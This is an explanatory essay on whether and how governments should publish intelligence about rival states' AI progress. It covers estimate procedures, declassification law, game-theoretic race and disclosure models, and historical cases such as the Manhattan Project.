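# Publishing intelligence on rival states' AI progress

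## What it means to publish intelligence on a rival's AI

Governments keep most of their intelligence on other countries' technology secret. Occasionally they publish some of it to influence a rival, allies or their own citizens, which is called strategic declassification. In the best-known recent case, the United States and Britain announced what they knew of Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments face the same choice with artificial intelligence, though the facts are harder to capture in photographs. If an intelligence agency believes that a rival state's best AI systems are ahead of its own country's, level with them or a year behind, ministers will set budgets and export rules based on that belief. Legislators, allied governments, AI companies and voters might also act differently if they knew of it, so somebody has to decide which of them to tell, how much to reveal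 and what proof to give.

### From raw reports to a National Intelligence Estimate

An agency begins with raw reports, such as an intercepted message, an informant's account, a satellite photograph or a paper in a foreign journal. Analysts weigh these against each other and write an intelligence assessment, which is their judgment and may be wrong even when every report behind it is genuine. In the United States, the most authoritative kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, produces it. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies.

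The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, describes how an estimate is produced. The council circulates terms of reference, a paper that sets the main questions and divides up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then review it together, line by line according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The agency heads and the Director consider the result before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

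This can take months. The council began scoping meetings for an estimate on terrorist threats to the United States in October 2006 and had a draft to circulate the following May, according to the security news site OODA Loop. The agencies can also work faster, as they did when they wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in about four weeks, but parts of that estimate were badly wrong. Neither pace suits AI well, since a lead of a few months could vanish while officials negotiate the wording, and hurrying risks similar errors.

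An NIE opens with its key judgments, which summarize its conclusions and are the part governments most often release. These judgments carry separate ratings for likelihood and confidence. For likelihood, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as a 55 to 80 percent chance, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55 percent. The confidence level (low, moderate or high) rates the evidence behind the judgment. ODNI (2007) explained in the definitions published with its Iran estimate that high confidence rests on good information or on a question that permits a solid answer, and that a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. Fortune (2025) wrote that low confidence suggests the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory.

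An estimate on AI might read: "The rival will probably match our best model within a year. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one source in one company." A newspaper would print the first sentence and leave out the second. ODNI requires analysts to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences so that readers do not confuse them. But a 2019 paper from the government's own intelligence college, the National Intelligence University (2024), found that most agencies used the same three confidence levels and disagreed about the criteria for them. All put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception, so "moderate confidence" may mean different things at different agencies.

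Agencies also disagree about substance. According to a CIA description of the process, any agency may record a dissent from any or all parts of an estimate, though the text as a whole remains the Director's official position. John McLaughlin, who once ran the process as deputy head of the CIA, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters judgments down. Dissents are therefore worth having, because they may be the only place where a sharp view remains.

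### Who may release it

American officials classify information under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Senate Intelligence Committee still treated as the governing order in August 2026. The information must be of a listed kind, and officials must be able to identify damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. One listed kind is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, which is broad enough to include foreign AI. Another is sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques agencies use to collect intelligence. Officials may even classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items separately do not, so an assessment assembled entirely from a rival's public papers and company filings could be classified. They may not classify information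 to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

Several people can undo the decision:

- **The originating agency.** The official who classified the information may declassify it, as may that official's successor or supervisor, or anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing.
- **The Director of National Intelligence.** The Director may declassify intelligence on sources, methods or activities, or order an agency to do it, after consulting the head of the agency that produced it. The order asks for consultation and does not mention consent.
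- **The president.** The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) traces this authority to the Constitution and extends it to documents from any executive department or agency.

Congress can also release intelligence, through a vote of either intelligence committee. The president then has five days to object, and a disputed case can go to the full chamber. In practice, the largest releases come from the top of the executive branch. Before the invasion of Ukraine, most senior intelligence and military officials thought the president had to make the decision to release intelligence, according to *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph by Jones (2026).

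Section 3.1(d) of the order contains the public-interest test. It starts from a presumption that information which still meets the standard for secrecy needs protection. "In some exceptional cases", however, the public interest in disclosure may outweigh that need, and then the information should come out. The agency head or a designated senior official strikes the balance "as an exercise of discretion". As the Congressional Research Service points out, the order never defines the public interest. The implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discretionary declassification* (2010), repeats the test and adds no criteria, and the provision gives nobody a right to take the matter to court. An official who considers publishing a judgment on Chinese AI can list the possible damage under familiar headings and has no agreed way to count the benefit. That tilts the decision towards silence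 unless a president or Director wants the release, in which case very little restrains it. (A Senate bill now pending would at least require notice to the intelligence committees.)

A mistaken release is also hard to take back. Under the White House order, an agency may reclassify published information only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the material without drawing undue attention to it. That condition is nearly impossible to meet once a document is on the internet.

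### How much a reader can check

Releases differ most in what an outsider can verify. The American record on the origins of COVID-19 illustrates this well, because officials and journalists have between them published nearly every kind of release.

Anonymous briefings are the hardest to check, because readers learn neither the official's name nor the document behind the claim. *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (Nilsson, 2025), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, describes authorised leaks to the press as a long-standing practice. Outsiders usually cannot tell an authorised leak from an unauthorised one. Still, press reports sometimes contain more detail than the official text. ProPublica noted that one official report on the COVID-19 virus gave neither confidence levels nor the names of several agencies. Readers could find some of the missing detail in the Wall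 Street Journal, which reported that the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence.

An official statement also identifies an agency that can be held accountable for the judgment. In January 2025 a CIA spokesperson, quoted by CBS News, said the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. The statement gave confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, which ODNI tells its analysts to avoid, and it described the evidence only as "the available body of reporting".

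A summary of judgments at least lets readers see how opinion divides. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, from August 2021, reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned with low confidence towards natural exposure to an infected animal, while one agency leaned with moderate confidence towards a laboratory incident. Two months later ODNI (2021) issued the declassified assessment itself. A full assessment with its dissents lets readers follow the reasoning and look for weak steps, although they still can't see the underlying reports.

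The last form is the underlying evidence. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know described a later release of nearly 400 pages on the virus, including a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and emails in which analysts weighed competing theories. The items the group singled out are analysts' papers, not raw evidence such as intercepts or photographs.

Selective release means publishing some of the relevant intelligence and withholding the rest, whether to protect sources or to persuade. A government can do this however much detail it publishes, for example by releasing ten genuine documents and withholding an eleventh. Governments also choose when to publish. The CIA's 2025 judgment was not based on new intelligence. The previous administration had commissioned the work, and Fortune reported that the new director, John Ratcliffe, ordered its release within days of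 taking office.

### Four reasons to publish

A government may hope to deter a rival by showing that it knows what the rival is doing. Nilsson adds that exposure can also hinder the rival by forcing it to divert effort into countermeasures, but doubts that disclosure alone will stop a committed adversary. Successful deterrence is hard to demonstrate because it means that something did not happen. This is even harder with AI, because a research programme continues for years, whereas an invasion is a single act with a date. A government would have to specify what it wants to prevent, such as a covert purchase of chips or the theft of a model.

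A second aim is to rally allies. Allied governments can receive intelligence privately, so publication adds value by reaching their parliaments and voters. This matters for policies such as export controls on chips, because a rival can still get chips from producing countries that don't join the controls.

Third, a government may want to forestall a false story. Jones writes that the Biden administration used disclosure to counter the disinformation with which Russia tried to justify its attack on Ukraine. With AI, the false story could be a rival's exaggerated account of a breakthrough or its denial of a theft. Speed matters more than completeness here, because a correction does little once people believe the story.

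The remaining aim is to inform citizens and firms so that they can make better decisions. Firms, unlike voters, can sometimes be informed without publication. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) favours faster security clearances or one-time access to secrets for leading AI vendors and researchers. The bill would also create a three-year pilot at the National Security Agency for sharing intelligence with developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

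A government can warn a rival privately, brief an ally in secret, or clear a company to see the intelligence. Only countering a public falsehood and informing citizens strictly require a public release. The aim also affects what a document should include. Doubts and dissents are a large part of what citizens need from a document meant to inform them, but they weaken one meant to deter or rally. An official who claims to be informing citizens while pursuing another of these aims therefore has a motive to leave out the doubts and dissents.

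### What an assessment of foreign AI would contain

The claim that a state is "ahead" in AI has no meaning without a named measure. *China is running multiple AI races*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that Chinese developers, working under industrial constraints and Beijing's priorities, are competing along other axes of progress too. A useful assessment would separate at least six components, and outsiders already know a good deal about some of them. Compute here means the computing power used to train or run AI models, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and test.

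| Component | What outsiders can observe | What mostly takes secret collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Published specifications, devices on sale, trade statistics | Smuggled quantities, true factory output |
| Compute | Data-centre buildings, company announcements | Which chips are inside and how many serve one project |
| Released models | Performance, by direct testing; for open-weight models, the parameters too | Undisclosed training data and methods |
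| Unreleased models | Hints in papers, hiring and executives' remarks | Their existence, abilities and release plans |
| Military use | Procurement notices, journals, exhibitions | What units have in service and whether it works |
| Intentions | Official plans and speeches | What leaders decide in private |

Findings about released models are easy to publish. A government that tests an open-weight model can publish the test along with the score without endangering informants, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat it. The Congressional Research Service judged that intelligence estimates are most valuable when they draw on sensitive collection or cover trends that outside experts know little about, and that on broad subjects they are no more reliable than good academic work. By that standard, secret intelligence on AI is most valuable when it covers unreleased models, military use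 and private intentions. Published judgments on these subjects would also be the hardest to check and the most likely to expose a source.

Even a complete account of the rival would answer only half of the original question. NIEs cover foreign developments but do not compare them with American capabilities and plans, as a net assessment would. For example, in late 1990, intelligence assessments predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war partly on that basis, but the ground fighting ended in days. A former committee staffer complained that the senators had never received "blue team" information about their own side's forces, such as the planned use of stealth aircraft.

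Private companies hold much of the blue-team information on AI, in models they have not released. Washington is starting to build its own measure. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the development of classified benchmarking for AI models among the provisions of a June 2026 executive order. If those results stay secret, readers of a published finding that a rival is six months behind would have to take the assessments of both countries' AI on trust.

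## What formal models say about disclosure and selective release

An accurate public account of a rival's AI could make both countries more careful or less. Game theorists have studied this with models of a race for a dangerous technology, in which each competitor can go faster by taking less care. These models are relevant to whether governments should want capabilities to be public. Economists have separately modelled sellers who know more than buyers and decide how much to tell them, which is relevant to how readers should interpret a release whose contents the government chose. Both kinds of model use illustrative numbers rather than measurements of real AI programmes, but they show which assumptions lie behind advice to publish or to stay quiet.

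### How the race model works

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state has a capability, x, which is fixed during the race and equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. The state then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the work, so the state's performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

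A state values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by its rival at 1 − η, where η (eta) stands for enmity. If η is close to 0, the state barely minds who wins, but if η is 0.9, a safe rival victory is worth 0.1, hardly better than a disaster.

The better performer usually wins, though luck plays a part. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

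e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Economists call this a logistic rule. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 98 percent when m is 20. If m is infinite, the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in new fields, where nobody knows which ideas will work, and high decisiveness once developers are refining something that already exists.

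The effect of cutting safety also depends on μ. A state that cuts its safety from 1 to 0 gains one unit of performance. If μ is 3, the gap in capability between the states is often larger than that, and the weaker state cannot close it by cutting safety. If μ is well below 1, cutting safety affects performance more than capability does.

Each state chooses its level of safety to maximise its expected payoff. For the first state, this payoff is s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

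### When capabilities are unknown, private or public

The states may not know even their own capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, thought this described the AI research of their day fairly well, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Two states in this position choose the same, fairly high safety level, because neither can tell whether it needs to cut corners.

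When each state knows its own capability but can only guess at its rival's, stronger states take more care. A strong state expects to win and is willing to give up some speed for safety, while a weak state cuts safety in the hope that its rival is also weak. Disasters therefore happen mainly when a weak state wins, which in a decisive race requires both states to be weak.

With public knowledge, how much safety each state gives up depends on the gap between them. If the leader is far ahead, the laggard could overtake it only by giving up most of its safety. A victory that will probably end in disaster is worth little, so the leader can take full care without fear of losing. If the states are close, a small cut in safety by either one could change the winner, which gives the other a reason to cut its own safety, and both end up reckless. For two states that know they are exactly equal, the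 payoff formula gives an equilibrium safety of 2/(mη), capped at 1. With η at 0.9, both take full care when m is 2, but safety drops to 0.37 when m is 6 and to 0.11 when m is 20.

Risk is low at large gaps because the leader acts safely. In a fully decisive race with η at 0.9, the laggard's safety never rises above 0.1, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the basic model, because only the winner uses the technology and the laggard never wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solved a version in which the loser's choices affect the chance of disaster, as they would if every test carried some danger. They found that risk rises the more the loser's choices count. A little evidence suggests that real people behave like the laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race and their opponents' moves influenced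 how often they chose the unsafe option, although they chose it less when the risk to themselves was high.

Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is stronger. In the paper's main figure, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The difference disappears at very low m, because cutting corners on safety gains almost nothing, so every state takes full care. Emery-Xu and colleagues also proved that it is always at least as safe for no state to know any capabilities, even its own, as it is for states to have private knowledge. Governments cannot choose that option because they already know about their own capabilities.

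Four historical cases, including the missile gap of the late 1950s, illustrate the model, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 represents a small gap made public. President Eisenhower responded by giving new priority to a delayed satellite project, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa represents a large gap kept private. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These examples fit the model, but one case per combination is too few to test it. Sputnik is better evidence that the Americans hurried than that they became careless, and South Africa's neighbours might not have raced even if they had known about the weapons.

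### The fully decisive race, worked through

When m is infinite, the model has exact solutions simple enough to check by hand.

Take public knowledge first, and call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these are equal, which happens at s = Δ/η. An advantage of 0.3 with η at 0.9 allows a safety of 0.33, and any advantage of 0.9 or more allows full safety. Averaging the leader's risk over all possible gaps gives, for μ of at least η,

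public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²).

With private knowledge, the equilibrium safety of a state with capability x is x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A state at that level has nothing to gain from a small cut in safety, because the extra chance of victory is worth exactly as much as the added risk in the races it would have won anyway. The more capable state always wins, so the overall risk is the average over the higher of two random draws:

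private risk = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) if μ is at most 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if μ is larger.

If neither state knows anything, both choose μ/(2η), again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster under each formula when η is 0.9.

| Spread of capability, μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

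At μ = 3, public risk is 0.27 (0.9/3 − 0.81/27) and private risk is about 0.13 (3.61/27), so publicity roughly doubles the risk. At μ = 1, public risk is slightly lower than private risk, at 0.63 (0.9 − 0.27) compared with 0.65 (1 − 2/5.7). The ranking changes because private risk falls faster as the spread of capability widens. The dangerous case in public is that two states are close in capability, and a wider spread makes this less likely. The dangerous case in private is that both are weak, which becomes much less likely. For large μ, public risk falls in proportion to 1/μ and private risk in proportion to 1/μ².

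According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, publicity is more dangerous than privacy in a fully decisive race when μ exceeds ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η). At η = 0.9 this threshold is 2.84, which contradicts their own equilibrium. Public risk is already higher than private risk at μ = 2 (0.38 against 0.30), and the two risks are equal at about μ = 1.44. The cube is probably a misprint for a square. At η = 0.5, the squared version gives 1.67, which agrees with the risk formulas, while the printed formula gives 2.42. Above an η of about 0.62, even the squared version fails, because the switch then falls in the range where the first private formula applies. A reader who relied on the printed formula would think publicity safer across a good part of the range where it is more dangerous in the model.

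The paper's main figure also uses μ = 1.44, so the two risks it plots must converge on the same limit, about 0.495, as m grows. Publicity is therefore more dangerous in that figure only when races are highly but not perfectly decisive. With a slightly smaller μ, private knowledge would be more dangerous when m is very large. The crossover at m = 6 depends on the chosen parameters, so it isn't a sound rule of thumb for AI.

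### The earlier result, and what changed

Armstrong and colleagues built the original model of rival teams developing AI, in which the team with the highest score always wins. They derived the exact formulas, and Emery-Xu's group showed that its own model reduces to them in the public case when m is infinite. Under the heading "the curse of too much information", Armstrong and colleagues argued that more information increases the danger.

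The report's own formulas do not always make public knowledge riskier. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, risk is about 0.42 under public knowledge and 0.56 under private knowledge. The report notes that publicity can be safer when capability and enmity both count for little. It suggests that teams should share more in such cases and keep their knowledge secret in others, but warns that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In the later model, public knowledge is also safer, even between bitter rivals, if luck plays a large enough part.

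The earlier report also covers races with more than two teams, which is closer to the situation in AI. When capabilities are public, adding teams always increases the risk. With μ at 3 and η at 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.27 to 0.51 when capabilities are public, and from 0.13 to 0.46 when they are private. Public races are still riskier, but by a smaller margin. At much higher values of μ, adding teams makes private races safer, because a weak team is then unlikely to beat all the others.

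To apply any of this to the United States and China, an official would need values for μ, η and m. The official might be able to make a rough guess at enmity. Decisiveness is harder to estimate because it depends on whether a lead of a few months in AI would give either country a lasting advantage, and people who follow the field closely disagree about that. The model also assumes that both states know m and agree on it, but publication could change their estimates. An official report claiming that the first country to reach some level of AI will dominate the rest implies that m is high, and readers who believe it have a reason to cut corners whatever gap it reports.

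### What the race model leaves out

In the model, when knowledge goes from private to public, both states learn each other's capability at the same moment. But a government that publishes an intelligence assessment has had weeks or months to act on it. The rival already knows its own AI, so it mainly learns how well the other side can observe it. Most of the new information goes to legislators, allied governments, companies and voters, none of whom are in the model. The model's results are therefore better evidence on whether states should spy on each other's AI, or open their programmes to each other, than on whether they should publish what their spies find.

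Companies are the most important missing players, because they decide how much testing to do before they train or release a model. An assessment that reaches them could have the effects described above, for better or worse. But American developers also race each other, and news that Chinese firms are far behind would not ease that competition. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing AI firms, recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

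The model also treats capability as fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that such races are too short for a state to raise its military budget by much. In practice, a larger budget is one of the most likely results of announcing that a rival is catching up, and sometimes the purpose of the announcement.

The states also make a single choice and never get to respond. Response changes the value of information a good deal. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continuously adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A shared risk of disaster appears whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Each firm may agree to hold back as long as it can see the other doing so. If firms keep new models hidden for some time before deploying them, a cheat can build a lead before anyone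 notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The result depends on the level of risk:

- When the risk of disaster is low, no firm holds back, however quickly it could detect cheating.
- At intermediate risk, firms can hold back if the hidden period is shorter than some maximum.
- When the risk is high enough, they can hold back however long models stay hidden.

Timely knowledge of a rival's unreleased models tends to endanger well-matched states in the one-shot race, but it can support restraint when rivals can respond to each other. An intelligence agency might supply that knowledge, provided it reports the rival's restraint and does so quickly. *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, is less encouraging. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that would ever stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster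 detection can at first discourage early stopping, because a firm that expects to learn promptly of its rival's stop has less reason to stop first and prefers to wait for confirmation. Early stopping returns as an equilibrium only when detection becomes very fast.

Finally, the race model assumes that public information is true and complete. In the fully decisive case, suppose that η is 0.9 and the leader's real advantage is also 0.9, so that accurate information would allow it full safety. If a misleading release convinces the leader that its advantage is only 0.3, it cuts its safety to 0.33. It then wins with a two-in-three risk of disaster, when it would also have won at full safety.

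The opposite error is to understate the rival. Suppose the real advantage is 0.3 and the leader believes it to be 0.9. The leader takes full care, and a laggard that knows the truth overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 0.3, lower than the 0.67 that accurate public knowledge would produce, but the leader has lost the race. Overstating the rival is still the worse mistake for the leader in the model, since it cuts the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.33, while understating the rival cuts it from 0.33 to 0.07. The officials who decide what to release may fear defeat more than accidents, and so consider understating the rival worse.

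### Why silence ought to give bad news away

The race model takes the state of knowledge as given and leaves voluntary disclosure to later research. Economists had already developed a theory of voluntary disclosure by sellers. If that theory applied to governments, selective release would be almost harmless.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside. He may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but he may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so, because buyers will pay more. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has fewer than 100, which gives the seller with 99 a reason to speak up, then the seller with 98, and so on. Through this process, which economists call unraveling, buyers come to assume that a silent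 seller has an empty box and that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) presents a version closer to the case of an intelligence file, which contains many items. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that the missing item is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

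"Unfavourable" here means unfavourable to the sender's case. A government that wants more money for its own AI programme would like to show that its rival is strong, so its bad news is evidence that the rival is weak. If unraveling worked, legislators would conclude that the rival was doing badly whenever the government went a year without publishing anything on the rival's progress, even if no law required disclosure.

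The argument assumes the audience knows that the sender has information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's real earnings. In its model, there is some chance that the manager has no information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Investors therefore can't be sure whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, which allows managers with bad news to withhold it.

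Even a small chance that a seller has no information lets many sellers with bad news stay silent. In the apple example, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If there is a 50 percent chance that the seller has never counted the apples, then in equilibrium a seller who has counted discloses the number only if it is above about 41. Buyers who hear nothing expect about 41, because they are averaging over uncounted boxes, which hold 50 on average, and concealed ones, which hold about 21. Even if only one seller in ten has failed to count, every seller who has counted fewer than about 24 apples can stay quiet. Sellers with high counts still disclose them, but those with the lowest counts don't, and buyers overestimate what their boxes hold.

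Intelligence on foreign AI fits Dye's case well. An agency may have no informant in a rival's laboratory and no idea what its unreleased models can do, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from an agency that knows but prefers not to say. An agency could remove the doubt by announcing that it has good information, but that would alert the rival to look for a leak. Dye's managers, like the sellers, could speak without damaging their firms, whereas an agency that publishes may lose its source. The public can therefore attribute any silence to ignorance or the protection of sources, both respectable explanations, without assuming another motive.

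Other conditions fail as well. Grossman's buyers can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee. Citizens can similarly check a government's published test of an open-weight model, but not its description of a model that the rival has never released. Grossman's sellers also know that buyers want more apples. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses a sender who is unsure what the audience wants, for whom saying nothing may be safest. A government faces a mixed audience, since a report that China is close behind may persuade one legislator to fund research and another to give up on export controls as useless.

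### Four reports out of ten

Without unraveling, a government can mislead people using only genuine documents. A small calculation shows by how much.

Suppose that informed people put the chance that a rival is ahead in AI at 30 percent. An agency then collects ten independent reports, each labelled either "ahead" or "not ahead". Each report has a 70 percent chance of being labelled "ahead" if the rival is ahead and a 30 percent chance if it is not. Four reports are labelled "ahead" and six "not ahead".

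The correct calculation starts with the prior odds that the rival is ahead, 30 to 70, or 3/7. Each "ahead" report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each "not ahead" report multiplies them by 3/7. The four "ahead" reports cancel four of the "not ahead" reports, leaving two "not ahead" reports to apply. The final odds are (3/7)³, or 27 to 343. The probability that the rival is ahead has therefore fallen from 30 percent to about 7 percent, which gives the analysts good reason to be less worried than before.

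Now the government publishes the four "ahead" reports without mentioning the others. A reader who takes them as the whole file starts from odds of 3/7, multiplies by 7/3 four times, and gets odds of 343 to 27, or a probability of about 93 percent that the rival is ahead. The analysts assign that same probability to the rival not being ahead, even though every published report is authentic.

A government that wanted to reassure the public could release only the six "not ahead" reports from the same file. Read alone, they bring the probability down to about 0.3 percent. That error is smaller in percentage points because the correct figure, 7 percent, was already low, but it would remove whatever caution the 7 percent justified.

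What the reader lacks is the size of the file. If the government publishes every "ahead" report it has, the same four documents support very different conclusions:

| Reports in the whole file | Withheld "not ahead" reports | Chance that the rival is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 93% |
| 5 | 1 | 84% |
| 6 | 2 | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 30% |
| 9 | 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 6 | 7% |

This is a numerical example of Milgrom's condition. A reader who can detect the withholding and knows how much was withheld reaches the right answer without reading anything more. The government could publish the number ten along with the four reports, often without putting any source at risk.

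How the government chooses which reports to release matters as well as how many it has. Suppose readers know there are ten reports, but think the government would have released four "ahead" reports whenever it had at least four, and withheld any others to protect sources. They can no longer assume that the remaining six point the other way. The government would have at least four "ahead" reports 99 percent of the time if the rival is ahead and 35 percent of the time if it is not, so the release raises the probability that the rival is ahead from 30 to about 55 percent. That is the best estimate those facts allow, but it is far from the 7 percent readers would reach if they knew the other six pointed the other way.

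Real intelligence reports are seldom independent. If the four "ahead" reports all repeat one informant, they should count as one, and read alone they justify a probability of 50 percent rather than 93. Accuracy matters too. If each report says "ahead" 55 percent of the time when that is true and 45 percent when it is false, four independent reports raise the probability only to 49 percent. Readers rarely know whether reports share a source or how accurate they are, although an honest confidence level would convey some of this. Governments can also publish judgments selectively by cutting the doubts out of a summary, as the United States did in its 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons.

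The example also shows that publishing evidence is not always better than publishing conclusions. Four original reports give readers more to check than a single sentence in which analysts put the chance at 7 percent. Yet readers could confirm that all four are authentic and still be badly wrong. They would have to trust the analysts more to accept the 7 percent figure, but that figure would be based on all ten reports.

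## Past claims about rival technology checked against later records

No one can check most claims about a rival's unreleased AI today. Some older claims about rival weapons are easier to check, because governments have since declassified their estimates and the rivals have opened their files, and in some cases their buildings, to outsiders. The United States built an atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and in the 1980s the Pentagon told the public that Soviet lasers could attack satellites. Each time the rival turned out to be weaker than Americans had feared. Officials had made two different mistakes: some kept reassuring information secret, and others published an alarming estimate without the analysts' doubts.

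These are famous overestimates, so they cannot show how often governments exaggerate. The CIA made the opposite mistake in September 1949, when it estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before the estimate.

### A race that Germany had left

By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that an atomic bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research, but never on the industrial scale of the American Manhattan Project. The Americans did not know this. The Nuclear Museum writes elsewhere that scientists in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and that Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other European physicists were extremely worried about what would follow. According to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research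 two years before the United States. It also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, used in one kind of reactor, after an Allied raid. Preston (2017), a Columbia University thesis, describes Allied intelligence on the German programme as fragments from many sources, which made it easy to fear the worst.

The belief in a race affected safety as well as speed. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The calculations made this look improbable, though Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about Germany was part of the reason the government pressed on, as their race model would predict for a state that thinks its rival is close. They also quote Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter alerting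 President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb in 1939. He later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. (They describe the remark as written to Roosevelt, but their reference is to Newsweek in 1947, two years after Roosevelt died.)

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. Documents from Rennes and Eindhoven led the team to Strasbourg, according to a book extract in Big Think. After French troops took the city in November 1944, the team captured several German physicists posing as medics. The physicists revealed nothing, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, read their papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government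 arsenal, September 1944* quotes a statement he made years later, pointing out that he had reached this conclusion eight months before the first American test.

Few people heard the news. The historian Mark Walker points out that Alsos was a unit of the bomb project, and Groves strictly limited what each scientist knew. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled resigning after a senior British colleague told him near the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Even some members of Alsos may have stayed nervous. In March 1945 one of them, the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, wrote that the Allies could still lose the war "if certain high explosives are developed in time". Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a compilation with unorthodox views on German wartime science, presents the letter as evidence that people still feared a German nuclear weapon. That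 reading is plausible but uncertain, because Kuiper did not mention atoms.

Telling everyone might not have changed much by then. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, every scientist at Los Alamos knew there would be no German bomb, and almost all of them stayed for the test in July. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the project's goal gradually shifted from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon, and its focus from Germany to Japan. Fear of Germany helped start the project, but by 1945 the government had other reasons to finish it.

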